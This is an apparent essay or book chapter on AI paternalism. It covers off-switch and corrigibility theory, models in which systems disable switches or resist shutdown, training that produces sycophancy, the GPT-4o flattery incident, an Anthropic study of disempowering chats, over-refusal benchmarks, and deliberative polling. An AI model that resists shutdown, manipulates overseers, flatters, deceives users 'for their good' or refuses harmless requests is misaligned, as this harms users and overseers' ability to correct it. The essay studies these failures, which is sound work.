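*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies that problem with a robot that has a plan but is unsure how good the plan would be for the human. The robot can carry out the plan without asking her, or switch itself off, which is worth nothing to either of them. It can also tell her the plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

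A robot that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. A robot that aims to serve a human but is uncertain what she wants has a reason to leave the switch alone. If she is rational, she will stop the robot's plan only when it would be bad for her, so letting her decide never makes the outcome worse, and it is strictly better when the plan might be good or bad. This works only because her decision carries information about the plan, which a shutdown caused by lightning would not.

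Real people make mistakes, and an illustration with invented numbers shows what difference this makes. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Now suppose she errs with probability *e*, whether by stopping a good plan or by allowing a bad one. Waiting then yields

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10+0.4e\times(-10)=6-10e$$

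If she never errs, waiting yields 6. If she errs 20% of the time, waiting yields 4, twice as much as acting alone. At 40% the two options are equal, and above that the robot serves her better by ignoring her.

The threshold of 40% is the robot's own chance of being wrong, and the two are equal whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size. A robot that is 90% sure of its plan should defer only to a person who errs less than 10% of the time, and one that is 99% sure should defer only to a person who errs less than 1% of the time. The rule leaves the decision to whoever is less likely to be wrong, which is a formal version of the immaturity argument. The rule does not take consent or legitimacy into account. If the pension system were 90% sure that the fund should stay shut, and estimated that the members err 20% of the time, it would keep the fund shut.

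Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes stop deferring to people. For example, they think it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. Few people would disagree, but in that case the parents have already chosen the car for the toddler.

The value of deferring also depends on which decisions people get wrong. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, who may value the booking at anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking an owner who is never wrong is worth 18. Suppose she is wrong in 20% of cases. Asking is still worth 17 if those are the cases where least is at stake, but only 8 if they are the cases where most is at stake, and then the robot does better to book without asking.

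*The Off-Switch Game* models human error in the more favourable way, with people rarely choosing wrongly when a lot is at stake. Defenders of the immaturity argument believe roughly the opposite, that humanity copes with ordinary decisions but fails at the largest ones. Evidence that people usually run their own lives well would therefore not settle which view is right.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that has no idea what its owner wants will wait for her permission, but it won't have anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and that extra deference reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfect, a robot will leave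 its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, because the uncertain robot in the paper's example still ignores anyone who errs half the time.

### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis from one decision to a long series. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward but must learn her preferences from her orders, some of which are mistakes.

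They prove that if the robot's model is correct, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and that it does better whenever the human is imperfect. This is because many orders contain more information than the latest one. If a man has asked for decaffeinated coffee on thirty evenings and tonight asks for ordinary coffee, he may well have misspoken. As the robot learns more, it obeys only the orders that are best for the person. It eventually gains most from disobeying the least rational people, although it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less reliable evidence.

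The advantage of a robot that sometimes disobeys depends on its model of what people can value. In the simulations, the human chose among ten actions, and ten features of each action determined its value to her. When the robot's model left out some of those features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included features she did not care about, the robot was more obedient and still gained from occasionally disobeying.

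This makes an incomplete model dangerous, because it will treat an order that serves a missing value as a mistake. Suppose the system that spends the believers' levy measures health and cost but not devotion. It will count every vote for a shrine as an error. A hundred such votes would not correct it, and might lead it to rate believers as unusually irrational. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how a self-modifying system could develop such a gap. If it discards concepts that do not help it earn reward, it may lose the ones it needs to represent fairness or consent, and would then treat human corrections about either as noise. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility and does not claim to have found it in deployed systems.

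Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to test whether its model of human values is missing something. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and, for each order, works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. If its model is complete and it estimates preferences by the method they favor, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the model is probably incomplete, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

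That is sensible advice for a robot with one owner, but it makes obedience temporary. Once the designers are satisfied with the model, they let the robot overrule people, and the test doesn't require those people to agree.

### Mistake or preference?

A machine that corrects people's mistakes must first distinguish those mistakes from their preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that it cannot do this from behaviour alone.

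They describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose a pension fund member called Ann draws out half her savings at sixty and spends the money on travel. All of these explanations fit:

- She cares more about travelling now than about comfort at eighty, and chose well.
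- She cares more about comfort at eighty, and gave in to temptation.
- She has no preference, and did it out of habit.
- She hates travel, and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

For any set of wants, some planner would produce exactly Ann's actions. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out silly explanations like the last one in the usual way, by preferring simple ones. Some of the silliest explanations are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of what Ann does. One is that she is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever she does. Another is that she wants nothing at all. A sensible explanation must also describe her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for wine,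 and why the effect is larger for chocolate. Reversing both her wants and her planner also adds almost no complexity, so we can't even use simplicity to tell what she wants from its opposite.

In one example, Alice plays poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to please him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. A helpful machine that could see Bob's cards would give her opposite advice in the two cases.

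People still understand one another, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, because no amount of observation can supply them. Many are uncontroversial, such as the assumption that Fred, who asked for the wrong box, did not want an empty one. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational.

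A machine that claims to correct our errors therefore relies on somebody's assumptions about what counts as an error. To call Ann's withdrawal a mistake, the firm has to assume how much a person of sixty should care about being eighty. It may have good reasons for that assumption, but it didn't get it from her bank records. It could ask Ann which explanation is right, but it would then have to decide how far to trust her account of herself. The proof means that the designers should state their assumptions and let the people affected dispute them, though it doesn't make all assumptions equally good.

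In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann draw a darker conclusion from Milli's result. If the best servant of an irrational person sometimes disobeys her, an even better one might take control from her altogether, or alter her so that she chooses well. In their model, this can count as overriding her, but leaving her as irrational as she was also counts, because the model has no natural default. They acknowledge that the model does not yet capture self-determination, which is usually what people who object to paternalism are defending.

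### When the machine is uncertain about the wrong things

A machine that defers to people only because it is uncertain about their values will stop deferring once that uncertainty is gone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another way to learn about the human may have a reason to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* treats this as the main objection to the approach. A system may do best by studying us until it has learned all it can, after which it has no reason to defer.

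A system can learn what we value only if it starts with the right possibilities in view. If it does, a defender can argue that we lose nothing when it stops deferring, because it will have learned our values and will do what is good for us. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that announces it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but doesn't yet know which colour that is. It would consult us about the colour, but not about whether we want paperclips. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar warning about a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The system would investigate whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

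*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single sign error in a program can make a system ignore human advice. In its example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky option's true value and advises the system. But one system in ten has a plus where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever she says. One time in twenty, the result is a loss of 50, which outweighs everything she gains the rest of the time.

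Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that obeying it would lose at least 2 points and perhaps 54. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can gain 0.9 points on average by asking for the safe option and shutting down any system that does something else. But a faulty system will still take the risky option if it can reach it by a route where the switch does not work.

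Milli's test for missing values would not catch every fault either. Carey imagines a system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, gives both the same label, and always performs the bad one. Each time the human orders the good action, the system records a correct prediction, so it passes the test and then does harm indefinitely.

The general objection is that people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, and a mistake can also remove the system's reason to let people use it. I think this rules out relying on the system's uncertainty alone. Uncertainty is still useful as one safeguard among others, since a system with doubts will consult people in many cases where a confident one would not.

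The reason to defer also weakens when the system knows things that people don't, as a superintelligence would most of the time. *The Oversight Game* reports a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that even a system that shares the human's goals can resist shutdown when it has private information. Suppose a system that runs a dam has readings from upstream that its operator can't see. If she would switch it off whenever it opened the gates at night, her decision would give it no information about whether a flood was coming, and it would protect her better by ignoring her.

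### Building in acceptance of correction

The alternative is to make a system accept correction whether or not it calculates that the person correcting it is right. Soares and colleagues call such a system corrigible. It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs its safety measures when they break, or reports the failure, and makes sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

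Corrigibility is a good reply to the charge of paternalism, because the system does not have to decide whether people are competent before deferring to them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulation to make herself impossible to fire. An ordinary employee can think her manager is wrong, say so, and even refuse a task, without claiming a right to keep her job. A corrigible pension system could likewise warn its members that they were about to make a mistake, but it would not stop them from replacing it.

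The results of corrigibility can also justify it. In the earlier example of a plan worth +10 or −10, say the human errs 10% of the time and the system estimates that it is 99% likely to be right. The system acts because it calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 8.9. But if it is overconfident and its true chance of being right is 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5. Built-in deference therefore loses 0.9 if the system's confidence is justified and gains 3 if it isn't, so deference does better on average when the chance of such overconfidence is above about 23%. The possible losses from a powerful system would be much larger than these, and some would be permanent.

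It is hard to give a system goals that make it corrigible. Suppose a system expects to earn 10 points if it keeps running. If it gets 3 points for shutting down when someone presses the button, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it gets 20, it has a reason to frighten them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues consider making the two amounts equal, so that the system is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Carey shows that a simple version of this is fragile, because the system would take the button apart if it could earn slightly more by reusing the pieces.

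In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They did not want a system that looked for ways around its restrictions and failed, since a smarter one might succeed. Carey would settle for a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could check rigorously, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it. The module would have to work even if the programmers had made large mistakes everywhere else.

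Some recent theoretical work makes deference a separate goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a system separate scores for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. These rank above its score for doing its task, so doing the task well cannot make up for disabling the switch. The paper proves that in a single decision such a system waits for the human even where one that only maximised expected reward would not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) brings the two approaches closer by treating shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which every act includes an instruction about whether to shut down.

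Engineers cannot write such priorities directly into today's large AI models, which acquire most of their behaviour in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a system with a settled goal will tend to treat human vetoes as a setback. It also discusses the researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that corrigibility might become a stable habit if training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. It is unclear whether the habit would survive in situations unlike those in training, and a proof about an idealised system doesn't settle this.

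*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial on balance are logically independent, so even a perfectly corrigible system may not do good. Suppose a system has detected the start of an epidemic and its operator, irritated by the alarms, switches it off. A corrigible system lets him, and people die whom an incorrigible one might have saved. Anyone who chooses corrigibility accepts that some human mistakes will go uncorrected, just as anyone who opposes hard paternalism accepts that some adults will ruin themselves. The epidemic is the harder case because the people who die did not make the mistake.

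Systems could still refuse some orders. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask when a machine should refuse an order, and stress that machines also make mistakes, so human operators should sometimes overrule a refusal. A system that declines to help with a robbery only stops its owner from using it as an accomplice. If it also stops him from turning it off, it has taken power over him. Corrigibility rules out resisting shutdown but allows many refusals.

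### When the human is a divided majority

Each of these models includes only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the human in the off-switch game could represent all of humanity, but they leave the effect of adding a second person to future work.

If the people all want the same thing and differ only in judgement, the earlier calculation still applies, with the majority's error rate in place of one person's. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time is wrong about 16% of the time, so a robot that is 60% sure of its plan should defer to the majority, though not to any one voter. If each voter is right 45% of the time, the robot should ignore the majority too. The robot would have to estimate for itself which case it was in.

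Conflicts of interest are a different problem, because a majority can reject a good plan without making any mistake. Suppose a plan takes 1 point from each of 60% of the people and gives 10 points to each of the other 40%. If everybody understands the plan and votes in their own interest, the majority switches it off, although people would have gained 3.4 points each on average. A robot built to maximise the total would therefore have a reason to disable the switch, so the proof that a robot should always wait for a rational human does not extend to a rational electorate.

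Here the robot would be overruling the majority for the minority's benefit, so this would not be paternalism, though it might still be unjust. The decision would also depend on comparing one person's points with another's. Behaviour can't provide that comparison because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, multiplying all of a person's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change what she does. If the minority's gains are worth half a point each instead of 10, everyone still votes the same way, but the plan loses 0.4 points per person. Somebody has to choose the scale, and that choice determines whether the robot overrules the majority.

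*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin to argue that the difficulty may arise even within one person. If values such as liberty and security have no common measure, the true utility function that a system in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. The system can assign a 70% probability to one such function and 30% to another, which leaves no chance that neither is correct. It would then treat people's hesitation as missing data, when they may still be deciding what matters to them. The same applies to a divided public. If the believers negotiated a compromise over their levy, they might split the money between shrines and clinics, and the compromise would bind them because they had agreed to it, not because it matched a function they already had.

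When a machine answers to more than one person, its designers also have to decide who controls the off switch. Nayebi (2026) recommends corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than trying to specify all human values. Corrigibility is fairly neutral between values, but it favors the people who hold the switch over those who don't. If any one of 100 people could stop the system, and each independently stopped a good plan by mistake 1% of the time, they would stop about 63% of good plans. If stopping it took a majority, they would stop hardly any good plans by mistake, but the majority could let through a plan that ruined the rest. Requiring fewer people to stop a system than to give it orders would protect minorities better, and it makes most sense where a stopped plan is easy to restart.

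Corrigibility is usually defined in terms of the programmers, which avoids this choice. In the pension fund, the programmers work for the firm. A perfectly corrigible system would shut down when the firm told it to, but it could also keep the fund closed against the members' votes for as long as the firm wished. The members would still be dominated, in this case by the firm. Corrigibility could answer the charge of paternalism only if the firm gave the members their own off switch.

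## Should today's AI models give people what they ask for or what is good for them?

Chatbots already advise hundreds of millions of people about money, health and marriage. A user may ask for praise, or for a message to send to her husband, when a different reply would do her more good. The reply she gets depends largely on how developers trained the chatbot, and much of that training rewards replies that people like at the moment they read them.

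### How a chatbot learns to flatter

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then usually refine it with human ratings, for which people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers now often add training examples that AI systems generate from written principles, but human ratings still play a central part.

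Suppose a pension fund member tells a chatbot that she wants to draw out half her savings and open a café. One possible answer calls the plan brave, and the other works out how little it would leave her at eighty. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, the usual statistical model gives it a score $r_f$ that exceeds the honest answer's score $r_h$ by

$$r_f-r_h=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.405$$

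If training runs to completion, it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by $e^{(r_f-r_h)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how closely the developers hold the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 58. A chatbot that used to give both answers equally often would then flatter her 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the honest answer. Developers usually stop training before this point, but the shorter training still makes flattery more likely.

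Raters also judge the advice within minutes, and nobody asks them again if the café later closes. Using professional raters doesn't solve the problem. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that raters tend to go by an answer's fluency, confidence and length when a question is beyond their expertise.

Giving users what they like can quickly go wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users were soon posting examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of its own testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a trial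 seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, and it can affect how people treat one another. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. The experiments measured what people intended immediately afterwards, not what they later did, but they are good evidence that people can prefer advice that makes their quarrels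 worse.

### A million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and two colleagues looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million ordinary consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less faithful to her values. They could rarely tell from a chat log what someone truly valued, so they mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest on a four-step scale. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of the second model's grades were within one step of theirs.

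About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and the other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

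Users typically asked Claude to judge a situation or write a message for them, and then accepted its answer. Some asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude told them that their partner was toxic or narcissistic. Others sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because users who regret a message may not return to tell Claude.

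Sharma and colleagues checked whether users liked such conversations by looking at a separate set that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but it stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering of two replies. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would therefore reward some conversations that users later regret.

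The grading depends on a view of the good life. A conversation gets the best grade for value judgements if the AI helps the user clarify her own values without imposing a judgement. But people who ask an old friend "was I wrong?" usually want an answer, and they may want one from a chatbot too. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. The regrets are stronger evidence of harm than the grades, because they come from the users themselves.

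It also matters that Anthropic was studying its own product. The company says Claude's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may be true, but the researchers counted harms and did not measure benefits. In a post about sharing its data with outsiders, Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses often address the companies' own questions rather than those of independent researchers. It has since let three outside institutions run their own studies of how people use Claude.

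### Needless caution

A chatbot can also fail people by refusing to help them. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, and GPT-4 about 6%. Developers have since reduced the problem. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor.

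Needless lecturing is harder to count than refusal, because whether a warning is needless depends on what the reader already knows. An avalanche warning that may save a beginner's life may only annoy a mountain guide. There is better evidence that chatbots flatter people than that they lecture needlessly, but this may only be because flattery is easier to measure.

A chatbot can flatter people less without being more paternalistic. If it tells the pension fund member that her café will probably fail, she can still open it. Mill would have called this a warning. The charge of paternalism is stronger when the chatbot withholds help she wants or steers her without her noticing.

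### One climber and two rulebooks

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and judgement it wants the model to have. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025, most recently in December. Suppose an experienced climber asks each company's model to help her plan a solo winter ascent without a rope. The climb is legal and endangers only her and any rescuers.

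Anthropic says that when a legal activity is dangerous only to the person who asks, Claude should weigh welfare against autonomy and "generally err on the side of their autonomy". So Claude should help with the route, the weather and the equipment. It may say plainly how dangerous the climb is, but Anthropic warns it against needless caveats and moralising.

OpenAI's general rule leads to much the same reply. If the model thinks a plan does not serve the user's broader goals, it should say so briefly and then normally respect her decision.

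The reply would change if the climber added that she didn't much care whether she came back. Both companies tell their models to take signs of suicidal intent seriously, so the model should stop discussing the route and focus on her safety. This is soft paternalism, though on weaker evidence than in Feinberg's example. His panel could question Mr. Roe for as long as it needed, but a chatbot has only the climber's messages to go on and may mistake a dark joke for suicidal intent.

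Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 people send the climber's original request and five of them are secretly suicidal. A refusal would fail the other 995 and would probably do little for the five, who could find the route elsewhere. If the message asked what dose of a drug is lethal, far more of the senders might be in danger, and a refusal would be easier to defend. Even then, the refusal would be paternalistic towards only some of them, as in Grill's chainsaw example.

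The companies differ more over users' long-term wellbeing. Anthropic allows people to rely on Claude in ways they would "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. What people would endorse is an idealised preference, so Claude has to guess it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on helping users on their own terms, within ranked rules, only some of which users can change. Like Anthropic, though, it wants its models to do more than obey. It tells them to support people's ties to the wider world, and says that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

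The private companies that wrote these rules have collected some public input, but each company decides its own wording and can change it. The climber did not vote on either document, though she can switch to another chatbot. Both companies also profit when users come back, so respecting autonomy costs them little, while honesty about a bad plan may lose them a customer. A written rule is not enough to overcome this incentive. OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic in February 2025, two months before it released the flattering update.

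### Fixed standards

Kazeev and Phan think developers should stop aiming at people's aggregated preferences altogether. They want every model to meet a fixed minimum standard, which is to solve the user's actual problem as competently as possible, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Models that meet this standard may adapt to local culture in anything from date formats to how much a career adviser should consider the family, but they may not fall below it, even where most people would like them to.

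Their main reason is that preferences can do great damage even when they are common and locally respectable. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of people in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe is never justifiable, and a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A chatbot that followed local opinion might help people get jobs through their relatives, and so strengthen a system many of them would rather escape.

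Some of this evidence shows less than they suggest. For example, they report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe this and still hate bribery. Most of their examples also concern harm to others, so a chatbot that refused to help would not be paternalistic.

The floor also does not clearly exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. Parents may lawfully hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions. Kazeev and Phan use "the rule of law" to mean predictable rules that apply to everyone, and a government can apply a cruel law predictably. An accurate model would have to report that hitting harms children, but to refuse to help a parent do it, the model would need a moral rule that is not on their list.

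Kazeev and Phan are more persuasive about what happens if developers reward good results instead of approval. Patients who overestimate a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, so a model trained to maximise recoveries could learn to exaggerate. It might likewise hide facts from the pension fund member to make her give up the café. They call this the "paternalism loophole" and describe it as the mirror image of sycophancy, because the model deceives people to help them rather than to please them. They therefore rule out dishonesty, however good the result. A model may still choose what to emphasise and how to order the facts, as a tactful doctor does.

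This rules out lies but not refusal, since a model could honestly tell the climber that it won't help because she might die. However, Kazeev and Phan judge competence by the user's goal. If the climber's goal is to reach the summit alone and get down alive, a competent model helps her do that, so their standards support the same reply as the two companies' rules.

### Helping people form their own values

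Other critics of preference-following worry more about machines simplifying people's values than about bad preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a record of choices doesn't show the reasons behind them. A woman who puts her career ahead of her friends looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure. The paper also criticises written principles, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If a student wants the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" does not settle whether the model should supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas.

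One proposal is for assistants to record a user's values and her reasons for them, in a form she can inspect and dispute. An assistant helping someone with "healthy living" would find out whether she wants to enjoy being active or mainly to improve her test results, rather than assume the second because it is easier to measure. Its proponents acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

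Researchers have tried using a chatbot to interview people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflecting on what mattered to them, they spoke of giving her a chance to consult trusted mentors, or of connecting the decision to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging about fairness, but it doesn't show that the interviews uncovered values people already had.

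The interviews may have helped to create those values. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences partly through being asked about them. In a well-known experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, though the figures were equivalent. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to manage how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and are not manipulated into them. In the café case, it matters whether the member likes today's answer and also whether a year of conversations leaves her better or worse at making her own decisions.

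That is a better aim than winning her approval, but it could justify a great deal of control. Even if it only wanted its users to think for themselves, a company that set out to govern how their values develop would have far more power over them than one that occasionally refuses a request and leaves their values alone.

### Who decides which preferences are flaws?

Kazeev and Phan rule out preferences that break their floor. Edelman and colleagues would separate values from fads, addictions and slogans, and one approach they describe also leaves out things that people want only as a means, such as wealth. They object that when economists "launder" preferences, somebody has to decide what counts as full information or addiction. The same objection applies to their own proposal, because somebody has to decide what counts as a slogan. A believer may want to spend the levy on shrines "because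 scripture commands it", and mean exactly that. An interviewer who treated her answer as a slogan, and kept asking until she mentioned conscience, would be replacing her value with one that other people find more acceptable.

In reply to a similar charge, Kazeev and Phan say that every part of their floor can be judged by a standard other than popular opinion. For example, developers can check accuracy against the facts and honesty against the model's own estimates. Kazeev and Phan admit that the choice of standards reflects a particular tradition, but say that AI researchers already accept these standards. They also want the floor published with reasons and open to challenge. This is a good answer where the facts settle the matter. Elsewhere, as Estlund would point out, agreement among AI researchers gives other people no reason to accept the standards.

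It is often hard to tell whose preferences developers are using. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values. It reports that 79% never defined values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values should count. Only 29 papers gave the number of human raters, which was usually below 100. The percentages are approximate, because pairs of readers agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, but they include influential work on the methods behind today's chatbots.

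When a choice mainly affects the user, she has the best claim to say which of her preferences are flaws. The pension fund member could tell her chatbot in advance to criticise every business plan, even when she is fishing for praise. If it later withheld praise, it would be following her own instructions, which Laukkonen and colleagues would call consented guidance. Developers could also ask for ratings a month later, when users have had time to see how the advice turned out. These would teach a model more about people's considered interests than immediate ratings, but would miss some serious mistakes. Most of the users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so they might well have given the same thumbs-up a month later. Developers have to check the model's answers against the facts to catch such cases.

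## Can public deliberation show what people would want if they knew more?

Researchers can inform a few hundred people about a subject and ask what they want, rather than predict what they would want if they knew more. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing a standard way of doing this in the late 1980s, which he called deliberative polling. Many people who answer an ordinary opinion survey have hardly thought about the subject. A deliberative poll records the views of a similar group after several days of reading, arguing and questioning experts.

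Suppose the pension fund's managers want to know whether the members would still vote to draw out half their savings if they understood the forecast. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a procedure that would work like this:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of a few hundred members and survey them.
2. They write a briefing with the best arguments for and against early withdrawal, and a committee of people with different views checks it for accuracy and balance.
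3. The sample meets, usually for a long weekend, and splits at random into small groups. A trained moderator takes each group through both sides' arguments without revealing his own view.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of competing experts.
5. The members answer the original survey again, in private.
6. A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion.

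Members don't have to reach agreement and don't vote by show of hands, so they are under less pressure to go along with the group. The control group is needed because members may also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the deliberation. If share prices fell sharply that weekend, both groups would probably become more cautious, and only the difference between them would be due to deliberation.

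Discussion seems to change opinions more than the briefing does. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls that tested the two separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. A system that predicted how people respond to facts alone might therefore produce a different answer from one that also predicted how they respond to each other, as coherent extrapolated volition is meant to do.

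### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 voters formed the control group. At the start, Democrats and Republicans sharply disagreed on 26 of the proposals. By the end, according to Stanford University (2021), they had moved closer on 22 of those, and the control group had changed little.

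Some of the shifts were very large. The two largest in this table come from *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026), and the rest come from Fishkin and colleagues.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come back | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
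| Give every newborn child a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Bzdek reports that many of the Republicans had thought undocumented immigrants paid no taxes, and that Democrats turned against the bond when they learned what it would cost. This supports part of the immaturity argument, because opinions that change so much in four days can't have had a firm basis. But it also suggests that ordinary adults can correct such mistakes without anyone overruling them.

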